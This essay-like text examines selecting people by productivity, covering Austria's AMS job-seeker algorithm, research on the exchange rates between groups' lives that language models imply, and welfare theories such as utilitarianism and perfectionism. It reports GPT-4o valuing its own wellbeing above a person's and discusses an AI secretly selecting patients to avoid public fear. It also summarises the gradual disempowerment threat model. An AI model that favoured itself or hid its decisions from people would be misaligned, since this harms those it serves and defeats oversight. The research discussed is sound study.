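In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced an algorithm that would estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. A leaflet from the social affairs ministry, *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), describes it as a computer-based model for improving the service's support. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) found that official documents put more emphasis on efficiency. The number of job seekers had risen while the budget stagnated, and the AMS wanted to spend its money where it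 would get the most people into lasting work.

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, explain the method they developed for the AMS. Its inputs are gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, employment history and the state of the local job market. Each characteristic has a coefficient, which the researchers estimated from the records of earlier job seekers. The model adds up a person's coefficients to get a score, s, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

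The full system consists of 96 such models, for people with different employment records and lengths of unemployment. Holl and colleagues published one as an example. It predicts whether someone who has just become unemployed will work for at least 90 days in the next seven months, not counting subsidised jobs. The comparison group consists of Austrian men under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, a steady employment record and a favourable local job market. Their score is 0.10. The probabilities below follow from the published coefficients if everything else stays the same:

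| Difference from the comparison group | Change in score | Chance of finding work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.29 | 45% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Woman aged 50 or over with a health impairment | −1.51 | 20% |

Living in one of the weaker local job markets lowered the score by up to 0.83, more than being over 50 did. Care duties counted only for women. AMS explained in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's equal treatment ombud, that in its data these duties had affected women's chances of finding work but not men's.

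The system then divided job seekers into three groups. People with more than a 66% chance of meeting the seven-month target had high prospects. People with less than a 25% chance of working for at least 180 days over the next two years had low prospects. Everyone else was in the middle.

#### How the groups affected support

The AMS planned to concentrate its spending on the middle group. According to Allhutter and colleagues, it argued that expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in the other two. A lower score could therefore lead to either more support or less. A woman whose gender moved her from the high group to the middle might get more help, while a man whose age moved him from the middle group to the low one might lose access to training. In its letter, the AMS said that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two.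 Older people and refugees were over-represented in the low group.

The AMS planned to offer people in the low group a choice between its ordinary advisers and outside centres that provided at least twice as much counselling. It also proposed higher hiring subsidies for people with worse prospects, and kept its special programmes for women, older people and disabled people. But people would need a favourable assessment of their chances of success to enter the most intensive programmes, such as training for skilled trades. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training.

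The AMS defended the model mainly by arguing that it described an unfair job market without making it less fair. The service also stressed that its advisers would discuss each result with the job seeker, could correct it, and would make the final decision. Wiener Zeitung's *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?*, a commentary on the ethics of the system, points out that employment services already used statistics to choose target groups. It argues that matching people to programmes better would make public spending more effective.

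That argument depends on how much each programme would improve a person's chance of finding work, but the model estimated only the chance itself. Suppose training would raise one person's chance from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first person gains three times as much, even though the second remains more likely to find a job. If the AMS was right that training rarely helped people in the low group, spending less on training them could be efficient, but a low score was not itself evidence of this. The target also left out how much a job would improve someone's life, so the system could have met its aim without maximising welfare.

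The predictions were also wrong for some people. The AMS said that up to 15 of every 100 people the system placed in the low group at the start of their unemployment would meet the two-year target. Allhutter and colleagues warn that such errors could become harder to see once the system was in use. If people in the low group received less help and then failed to find work, their records would seem to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model would learn from those records.

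#### The legal outcome

In April 2019 the AMS said it had so far only categorised people and had not yet treated anyone differently because of the model. It planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from January 2021, but Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The authority objected that no law specifically authorised this kind of profiling and that advisers might in practice leave the decision to the computer, according to a later ruling by the country's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

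A lower court overturned the ban in December 2020, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside three years later. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land reports that the judges found that advisers had real authority, because they had to interview each job seeker and could change the result without the system overwriting their changes.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting the system's "continued use" and notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. But according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban forced the AMS to delete the system and its data in 2020, and the head of the service says he will not revive it. He added that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead. The case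 concerned data protection law, so the ruling does not settle whether it is fair to give people less training because they are less likely to find work.

### Do institutions look after people because they need their labour?

In all these cases, officials chose a criterion and applied it to individuals. Two works from 2025 describe how unproductive people could lose support without anyone choosing to rank them. Both start from the claim that states and firms treat people well partly because they need those people's work.

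*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. If AI gradually replaced people in these roles, institutions could keep growing while responding less and less to what people want, even if no AI rebelled. A firm that kept its human staff would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs, and a government that depended on revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People would then have less power to change the rules, which would make it easier to replace them in other roles.

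*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the effect of advanced AI to the "resource curse". Rulers who can live off oil revenue have less need for a healthy, educated population to tax, and some have invested little in their people. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to affect governments and companies similarly, because it would give them income that doesn't depend on most people's work.

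Firms already have reasons to dismiss employees they consider unproductive. According to Kurier's *KI im Recruiting*, 26 former employees are suing Meta over an AI-assisted assessment tool. They allege that during mass layoffs the tool disproportionately rated people with disabilities or long periods of sick leave as unproductive and proposed them for dismissal. Even if the court upholds these allegations, a firm choosing among its workers is very different from a society that no longer needs any.

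One reply to the argument is that rich democracies already spend heavily on people who do not work. Retired people receive pensions and medical care long after their employers stop needing them, and they can vote against politicians who threaten either. Drago and Laine could answer that these protections developed in societies that depended on mass labour, and that today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves. Pensions therefore show that institutions can protect people who produce little, but not that they would still do so if nearly everyone produced little.

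Being needed can also make people worse off. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and T4's doctors spared productive patients because the state wanted their labour. Work gives people bargaining power mainly when they are free to withhold it. This suggests that much of the protection the argument attributes to labour comes from legal and political rights, though workers have often won those rights by threatening to strike.

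The comparison with oil is uncertain too. Norway became rich from oil and kept a generous welfare state, which Drago and Laine attribute to the strong institutions it already had. In a 2011 study of countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make governments more authoritarian. If they are right, income that does not depend on workers is less dangerous than the analogy implies. But even an oil state needs people to run its ministries, police its streets and fight its wars, and sufficiently capable AI might do all of these jobs.

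A more optimistic reply is that AI could strengthen people's political power. If ordinary citizens had reliable AI advisers, they could notice that they were losing influence, organise, and vote for a share of the new wealth while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each system obey its user would be enough, because competition could push people to hand decisions to AI even when they would all prefer to keep them. Citizens' ability to prevent this depends largely on whether they act before their labour loses its value.

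## Do current AI systems value some groups above others?

A language model has no readable list of welfare weights, so researchers infer how it ranks groups of people by asking it to choose between them many times and calculating which ranking best explains its answers. In the best-known result, from 2025, a team reported that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Later work suggests that such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. Models also favour people from poorer countries in some tasks and people from richer countries in others.

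### How researchers calculate an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that are worth one life in another, judging by a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated these rates from forced choices. Their prompt describes two outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country from a terminal illness and saving some number in another, and the model must answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer.

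The researchers asked the model about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order, because some models answer "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign of indifference. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, but its choice did not depend on the order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into a 50/50 split.

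They then gave every outcome a utility, using a model in which the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. The function Φ, from the normal distribution, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability, which is 50% if the averages are equal and 84% if the gap equals the square root below it. A computer adjusts all the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible.

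Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, relating the number of people saved, N, to utility:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their curves give the same utility. Suppose a is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person has a utility of 1.15, since ln(1) is 0. Saving ten Americans also has a utility of 1.15, since 0.5 × ln(10) is 1.15. The exchange rate is therefore ten Americans to one Japanese person.

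Because of the logarithm, saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of 10. An exchange rate is therefore not a welfare weight, since in a weighted sum every extra life in a group would add the same amount. A high rate can also mean that a model's choices depend little on how many people are saved. If a is the same for both countries and their values of b differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is 1.6 when a is 1 but 12 when a is 0.2. The preference for one country is equally weak in both cases, but when a is 0.2 the model barely distinguishes saving one person from saving several.

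### GPT-4o's ranking of countries

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o made choices that valued 1 life in Japan about as much as 10 in the United States. It ranked lives in Nigeria highest, followed by those in Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is almost exactly the reverse of their order by income per head, and so the opposite of the bias towards productive people that many fear from a machine. It would still be alarming in a system that distributed medicine. The researchers also experimented with retraining a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly.

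The team also compared how GPT-4o valued years of healthy life for particular individuals. It ranked an unnamed middle-class American above the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Oprah Winfrey and the businessman Elon Musk, which does not look like a ranking by wealth or achievement. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above the middle-class American's, but the prompt referred to the model as "you", which it may have taken to mean a person. In a small test of the related GPT-4o-mini, "you" received much less value once the prompt explained that it meant an AI assistant.

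The fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices between pairs that the researchers had left out of the fitting, whereas they would predict about 50% of random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also translated the prompts into six other languages, introduced typing errors and surrounded the questions with unrelated software code, and the utilities remained strongly correlated across these versions. But these checks covered whole sets of outcomes, so they could miss changes in how the model compares two groups of people. GPT-4o may deny preferring any country's people if asked directly.

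OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has since replaced it several times. Its ranking is now useful mainly for judging the method.

### What happens when the question changes

An independent researcher reran the experiment with the team's published code and changed one feature of the prompt. The original options mention only the people who are saved. The new options also mention the people who die, so that choosing the Japanese patients explicitly means letting the American ones die, and the reverse. GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker:

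| Value of one life | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American, in Japanese lives | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian, in atheist lives | 0.17 | 0.73 |

In this rerun, one Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives under the original wording and about 1.7 under the new one. For one Nigerian life, the figure fell from about 12 American lives to about 2. The order of the three countries stayed the same.

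The researcher suspected that GPT-4o had treated the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. Suppose one report says that doctors cured someone of malaria in Nigeria, and another says they cured someone in the United States. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the first report is simply good news. The second also means that someone in the United States had malaria, which might be a sign of an outbreak. A person could prefer the news from Nigeria while caring equally about both patients.

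Mazeika replied that his team had meant to ask about the states of the world that such news implies. He said that stating the deaths describes different states, so he would not expect the utilities to stay exactly the same. He said the malaria example did not apply, because people everywhere get terminal illnesses, and that adding "who would otherwise die" had made little difference to the results. He also thought the original prompt already made it fairly clear that saving one group meant losing the other. The critic asked why spelling this out had then reduced the differences so much.

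Mazeika's reply defends the calculation, but it does not show that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese patient. Most of the preference disappears when the choice is made explicit, as it would be for a hospital deciding whom to treat. The remaining rate of 1.7 comes from a single informal rerun and may be partly noise.

Forcing a model to choose can also make it look more partial than it is. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o the option of a neutral answer when it compared lives in different countries, and it usually chose that option. Without a neutral answer, a model has to break ties somehow. Averaging over both orders of the options cancels out a habit of always answering "A", but not a habit of picking the poorer country, which the method would record as a strong preference. If the model also treats any two rescues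 as equally good, regardless of how many people each saves, this second habit could produce a very high exchange rate.

Mazeika also reported that exchange rates were much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, though he gave no figures. He compared answers given without and with reasoning to people's fast and slow thinking. An AI that decided who lived or died would probably reason first, since models that reason are now cheap and generally perform better. But a developer could turn reasoning off where responses must be fast, such as in ambulance dispatch.

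### Newer models and realistic tasks

In late 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to newer models, comparing people by race, sex and immigration status. Most of the models valued white people's lives far below those of other races. GPT-5 valued the other racial groups almost equally, but valued a white life at a twentieth of the others. All the models preferred saving women to men, though xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to treating everyone equally.

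The results for immigrants can depend heavily on the term used. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group on the list and "illegal aliens" less than almost any other. The implied exchange rate between the two was more than 40 to 1, even though the terms describe largely the same people. The model was probably responding to the tone of the words.

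This list also included skilled immigrants, a group defined partly by its economic contribution. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued them about half as much as immigrants in general, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 valued them about one and a half times as much. GPT-5 treated nearly all groups of immigrants alike. These models therefore had no shared tendency to favour skilled workers, although the doubts about the method apply here too.

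People usually ask a model to choose as part of a larger task, such as writing an article. Trhlik, O’Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task affects the choice. They gave five models, including the 2026 releases Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, the same pairs of outcomes in five settings. In four settings the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and in the fifth it was given only the question. The models could reason at some length before choosing. The 50 outcomes included gaining or owing money, saving animals, and preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions.

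The models' broad ranking hardly changed. In every setting, they ranked saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above owing it. But 61% of the outcomes changed position between at least two settings by more than chance would explain. To measure how much the strength of the preferences changed, the researchers calculated the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's in each setting, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. For example, a ratio that rose from 2 when the model was writing a school essay to 4 when it was writing a Reddit post had shifted by a factor of 2. The median shift, averaged over the five models, was 2.47, and it was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68.

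That figure covers all pairs of outcomes, many of them unrelated to human lives, and these ratios become unstable when a utility is close to zero. It is therefore not a margin of error for the rate between Japanese and American lives. When Trhlik and colleagues compared human lives with a gain of $1 million, the median shift was 1.84. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for none of them when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it saw only the question.

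The models differed in how consistently they ranked the 14 outcomes about human life. The correlation between the two least similar settings was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.42 for the Chinese model Qwen3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that always ranked a prevented death above an added year of life would get about 0.75 even if it ordered the regions at random. So one model can keep much the same order of regions while the strength of its preferences varies, and another may not keep the order. All five models reasoned before they chose, so reasoning alone does not make the results consistent.

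### What an hour of someone's time is worth

Another experiment is more closely related to productivity, because economists often value an hour of someone's time by what that person could have earned in it. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, had five models decide whether to accept a payment on behalf of a user whose appointment would be an hour late. They varied only the user's country, across 193 countries, and offered between $1 and $25 in 50-cent steps. For each country, they estimated the amount at which the model switched from refusing to accepting.

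All five models demanded the most for users in Europe, and four of them demanded the least for users in Africa. The right-hand column of the table gives R², the share of the variation between countries that a straight-line relationship with average income accounts for:

| Model | Africa | Europe | R² with average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 0.82 |
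| GPT-5.4-Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 0.24 |

Two of the models therefore valued people's time largely in line with income, while the other three followed income much more loosely. The valuations also tracked national output per head imperfectly. Most countries in Asia and South America received lower values than the overall pattern would predict from their output, and most in Oceania received higher ones.

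A lower price need not mean that a model gives the user's welfare less weight. To someone who lives on $6 a day, $1 may be worth as much as $10 is to someone who lives on $60. An assistant that accepted these amounts for the two users' hours would be treating those hours as equally valuable to them. The danger is that someone else may compare the prices. If a clinic had to delay one of the two patients and wanted to pay as little as possible, it would always delay the poorer one. Adding up the IPCC chapter's dollar values for lives caused the same problem. The models were also told only the user's country, so a well-paid surgeon in Lagos would get the price for an average Nigerian.

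The prices also depended on the prompt's wording. Mistral Large 3 gave different prices to different countries under two versions of the prompt and $25 to every country under a third. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave most countries $25 under one version. Someone who tested only that version might conclude that these models valued everybody's time equally, when their prices had reached the $25 maximum. The $1 minimum may also hide differences, since GLM-5.2's average for Africa is barely above it. He and colleagues note that they made all the offers in US dollars, and that an hour's delay may bother people more in some cultures than in others. They take no position on whether equal prices or prices that follow local incomes would be fairer.

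### Dividing work among more and less productive recipients

In the simulation by Shi and colleagues, language models distributed tasks among 12 smaller models, which were distinguished by their productivity. The allocators saw the recipients' public ratings and got feedback on how efficient and equal their allocation had been so far. The researchers designed each series of tasks so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout, which forced the allocators to choose between higher output and equal shares.

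They measured equality by subtracting the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 1. If some of the recipients share all the tasks equally and the others get none, the score is the fraction who get any. For example, three recipients out of 12 would give a score of 0.25. The researchers also tried some simple rules for comparison:

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
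| Rule: choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 54 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 35 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44 |

All 20 models tested divided the work less equally than random choice did. GPT-5-High's equality score was the same as if five of the 12 recipients had shared all the work. Yet even the most efficient model scored only 69 for efficiency, compared with 122 for the simplest efficiency rule. Grok 4 divided the work quite unequally and was still less efficient than the rule that always picked the recipient who had received the fewest tasks.

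Shi and colleagues describe this as a strong preference for efficiency, but a system that maximised output would have been much more efficient. The models concentrated work on certain recipients without reliably picking the most productive ones. One possible reason is that they kept only the three most recent rounds in view and may have relied too much on the public ratings. If a health ministry's AI made the same mistake, it could neglect some patients because of their reputation, with little benefit to anyone else.

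The allocations were also easy to influence. Limiting the length of the models' answers, which left less room for reasoning, made the division more unequal, while threats or temptations in the prompt made it fairer. The experiment shows that a model may concentrate opportunities on a few recipients even when it is regularly told how unequal the result is. But the recipients were computer programs with code names, so the experiment cannot show how models would treat people who would suffer from losing their work.

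### Requests for help

When the task is to help someone, the larger models tend to favour people from poorer countries. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to act as a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In one experiment, the model had to choose between a researcher from one of 32 countries in the Global North and a researcher from one of 80 in the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer regions. In another, it chose among an undergraduate, a doctoral candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor.

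GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured researchers from the Global South. Most of this preference followed income. It was strong when the researcher's country was poor, and weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the Global North whatever the countries' incomes. The small models differ from the large ones in size, training data and safety training, so the study cannot show which of these explains the difference.

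Most models put doctoral candidates first, although Claude preferred tenured professors when the request was for the CV. The preference for doctoral candidates could reflect need, since they may have less access to journals than professors. It could also reflect a guess about who would use the material best, which is closer to favouring expected contribution. Both motives would favour doctoral candidates here, so the results do not distinguish between them.

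These preferences did not appear in an earlier trial by AlDahoul and colleagues, in which each model received one request at a time and approved every one, whatever the country. This left no differences to measure, so the researchers introduced the forced choice. A professor can send the same article to two people, so in practice a model's ranking of the requesters might never affect anyone. But giving a drug or hospital bed to one patient can mean that another goes without.

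Tests of models on medical cases are less reassuring about income. *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having high incomes, while those described as having low or middle incomes more often got basic tests or none. The models also sent homeless patients to urgent care or invasive treatment more often than the medical details justified.

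Income affected these models' recommendations when it should have been irrelevant to the diagnosis. The models may have treated poorer patients as unable to pay, or repeated a pattern from real hospitals, where richer patients often get more tests. However, a scan is not always better care, and the models did not have to deny one patient a scan to give one to another.

### From answers to actions

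A single ranking of groups does not easily explain all these results. Trhlik and colleagues re-examined an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o-mini to make 20.3 million comparisons between places and found that it favoured rich, Western ones. GPT-4o's answers differed in less than 3% of cases. Yet GPT-4o favoured Nigeria over the United States when choosing whose lives to save. The audit's questions ranged from measurable facts to matters of taste, such as where people are more beautiful. A model might answer these questions from popular stereotypes but respond to need when lives are at stake.

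If this is right, a model can favour productive people without having any general preference for them, because the person who sets the task can supply the criterion. A model that would favour the poorer of two researchers asking for an article might still put workers first if a ministry asked it for a plan to get the best economic return on its health budget.

It is still uncertain whether models act on the preferences they express. Mazeika and colleagues looked for evidence by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predict not only choices between "A" and "B" but also open answers. But the questions were hypothetical, and a model can easily tell them from a report of a real fire. People's answers to questionnaires also differ from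 their behaviour in emergencies.

None of these studies gave a model control over real medicines, jobs or money, and none tested the most capable models available by October 2026. A model that approves every request when it can may rarely act on a preference it shows when forced to choose. But an AI agent that booked appointments and negotiated payments for millions of people would constantly make small choices between them. Even a slight preference could leave one group worse off without any single decision looking wrong.

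## Can theories that promote welfare reject selection by productivity?

Utilitarians have as much reason as anyone to object to an AI that values a life more in one country than in another, because their theory counts everyone's welfare equally. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's, unless there are special grounds to expect more good from helping one of them.

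Peter Singer bases his ethics on equal consideration, the principle that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he imagines a society in which people who score above 125 on an intelligence test may own slaves and people who score below 100 become slaves. Singer objects that people's interests in avoiding pain, having enough to eat and enjoying friendships do not depend on how intelligent they are. These interests do not depend on how much people produce either. Equal consideration therefore rules out an objective that multiplies an engineer's welfare by 1,000 and an unemployed man's by 1.

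Equal consideration of interests does not require treating people equally. Singer describes two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. A rescuer with two doses of morphine should give both to the first victim, because her interest in relief is stronger.

Equal consideration also does not rule out helping someone first because other people gain. In the earlier choice between retired people with arthritis and injured nurses, the interests of the nurses' patients count equally too. A retired woman who misses out therefore cannot complain that her pain counted for less than a nurse's, though she can complain that she lost her treatment for a reason unrelated to her condition.

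### Why utilitarians distrust selection

Most utilitarians would not want hospitals to rank patients by their usefulness, because they expect the ranking to do more harm than good. One reason is that doctors would make mistakes. Suppose two patients need the same bed, and saving the more useful one would do 10 units more good than saving the other. A lottery picks the more useful patient half the time, so it achieves 5 of those units on average. Doctors who identify that patient correctly 55% of the time achieve 5.5. If assessments and appeals reduce the total good by 2 units, the lottery is better. Doctors could also abuse the ranking, for instance by rating their friends as more useful.

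Selection would also frighten people, and Mill called security the most vital of all interests. Suppose choosing patients by usefulness would raise welfare by 2,000 units a year in a city of a million people. If worry about being passed over lowered each resident's welfare by 0.003 units a year, the total loss would be 3,000 units, so the city should not choose patients this way.

This argument protects large groups better than small ones. Nearly everyone expects to grow old, so refusing to treat retired people would worry nearly everyone. Refusing to treat people born with a severe disability might worry only 50,000 people, counting their families. Even if each of them lost ten times as much, the total would be 1,500 units, which is less than the 2,000 gained.

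Utilitarians also worry about precedent, since each exception makes the next one easier to justify. Bishop von Galen made this argument in his sermon against the T4 killings.

R. M. Hare turned such points into a general theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). People are short of time and information and tend to favour themselves, so they usually do more good by following general rules than by calculating the consequences in each case. "Treat patients according to medical need" could be one of those rules. But Hare also imagined an "archangel" who would not need rules, because it knows all the relevant facts, thinks instantly and has no bias.

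A very well-informed AI might come close to this. If it could identify the more useful patient 95% of the time, it would achieve 9.5 units in the hospital example, and its assessments might use almost no resources. It could also prevent fear by hiding what it was doing. Sidgwick accepted that an act could be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and he thought utilitarians should keep that opinion fairly secret too.

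Some of the utilitarian replies would still apply. Better forecasts do not stop the people who control a system from abusing it. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether its forecasts are well founded or merely stated with confidence. A mistake in a widely used model could harm patients in every hospital that relies on it, not just one doctor's patients. Such a model also makes thousands of decisions by the same method, so people would probably notice the pattern in the death rates and become afraid.

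These are good reasons for a utilitarian to forbid today's systems from selecting people. But they all depend on facts that could change, and a maximiser would have reason to start selecting people once it was confident that those facts had changed.

A utilitarian can also deny that selection by productivity is always wrong. Many people who reject utilitarianism would still vaccinate nurses first in an epidemic. If saving a nurse rather than another equally sick patient means that three other people will live, refusing to consider those three also needs a defence.

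### Giving priority to the worse off

In another of Singer's examples, one victim has already lost a leg and may lose a toe from her other foot, while a second victim may lose a leg. Rescuers have supplies to treat only one. Equal consideration favours saving the leg, although this helps the person who is better off. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they would give the toe more weight than Singer does, though perhaps not enough to save it over the leg.

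In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, Ann's welfare from c units is 2√c and Ben's is √c, so maximising the sum gives Ann 80 units and Ben 20. A prioritarian could instead maximise the sum of the logarithms of their welfare. Ann's term is then ln(2√c), which equals ln(2) + ½ ln(c), and Ben's is ½ ln(c). The ln(2) is constant, so it doesn't affect the best division, and each of them gets 50 units. Maximin gives Ann 20 units and Ben 80, which makes them equally well off.

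| Rule | Units for Ann and Ben | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add welfare | 80 / 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Add logarithms of welfare | 50 / 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Maximin | 20 / 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Prioritarians could add the square roots of people's welfare instead of the logarithms. This favours the worse off less strongly, so Ann gets 61 units. With logarithms, multiplying someone's welfare by a constant doesn't change the allocation, so even a super-beneficiary with a welfare of 10√c would get no more than 50 units.

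However, logarithms make the result depend on where each person's scale starts. If the designers raised their estimate of Ben's welfare by 5 units at every level, his share would fall from 50 to 35. With a plain sum, his share would stay the same.

Maximin can also impose a large loss on one person for a small gain to another. Suppose an illness reduced Ben's welfare to 0.1√c. Maximin would give him 99.75 of the 100 units. Compared with equal shares, this would raise his welfare by about 0.3 and lower Ann's by about 13.

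All of these rules allow instrumental value to count, because they rank outcomes by the welfare people end up with, whatever the cause. Suppose a nurse and a retired man need the same operation, and a hospital can operate on only one of them. The operation would raise either patient's welfare from 4 to 9. The nurse looks after a paralysed woman, whose welfare will be 4 if the nurse recovers and 1 otherwise.

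Treating the nurse leaves the three people with 9, 4 and 4, and treating the man leaves them with 4, 9 and 1. Treating the nurse gives the higher total, 17 to 14. It also gives the higher sum of logarithms, because the product of the three numbers is higher, 144 to 36. It ranks higher under maximin too, because the worst-off person has 4 rather than 1. Priority for the worse off therefore strengthens the case for treating the nurse first, because the person who depends on her is the worst off.

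If the nurse worked for a rich man instead, and her recovery raised his welfare from 20 to 23, treating her would still produce more total welfare. Maximin would give no reason to choose her, because the lowest welfare would be 4 whichever patient the hospital treated. Under maximin, people's contributions matter only when they benefit whoever is worst off.

### Perfectionism

A designer could give everyone a weight of 1 and still favour some people through their definition of a good life. Perfectionists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it develops valuable human capacities, such as knowledge, virtue and artistic skill, whether or not the person enjoys it. If a scientist's next ten years would contain more of these goods than a labourer's, a maximiser would save the scientist even if her work benefited nobody else.

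The English philosopher Hastings Rashdall took this idea to a terrible conclusion in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907). He accepted that one person's good counts as much as an equal good for anyone else, but he thought some people were capable of a higher kind of life. He gave an example that he expected few readers to question, arguing that the "higher races" could not improve their social condition while competing with the "lower" ones. He concluded that the welfare of countless Chinese and Black people, and perhaps eventually their existence, would have to be sacrificed so that far fewer white people could live a higher life. He conceded that equal consideration, in its most obvious sense, could not justify this.

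Rashdall's argument combines a theory of value with a racist belief about who can live well. Like Edgeworth, he relied on a ranking of peoples that he had not shown to be true. Without that ranking, his conclusion about races does not follow. But an AI that accepted his theory of value could still favour the most accomplished individuals, even if its information were accurate.

Modern perfectionists have tried to show that their view supports much more equality. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), argues that people compete less over developing their abilities than over consumption. If one person learns a language or solves a problem, others can still do the same, and often find it easier. Extra resources also contribute less to someone's development once she has enough for a decent education and some leisure. Other perfectionists, such as Richard Arneson, combine an objective account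 of the good life with giving priority to people whose lives go badly.

Hurka's points make a good case for spending on ordinary schools rather than on a few geniuses. They help less when a hospital has one donor heart and must choose between a chemist and a man with a severe learning disability. To treat the two patients equally, a perfectionist would need a further principle, for example that a person's achievements do not affect the value of saving their life.

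### Super-beneficiaries

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose. Maximising total welfare therefore seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that conscious AI systems could be actual utility monsters.

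They call such a being a super-beneficiary and describe nine ways one could arise. Some involve resource use and speed. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. On fast enough hardware, a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

Others involve the quality of experience. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Designers could build minds without that limit on pleasure. Perfectionism faces the same problem, since digital minds might also exceed us in knowledge and virtue and take on harder projects.

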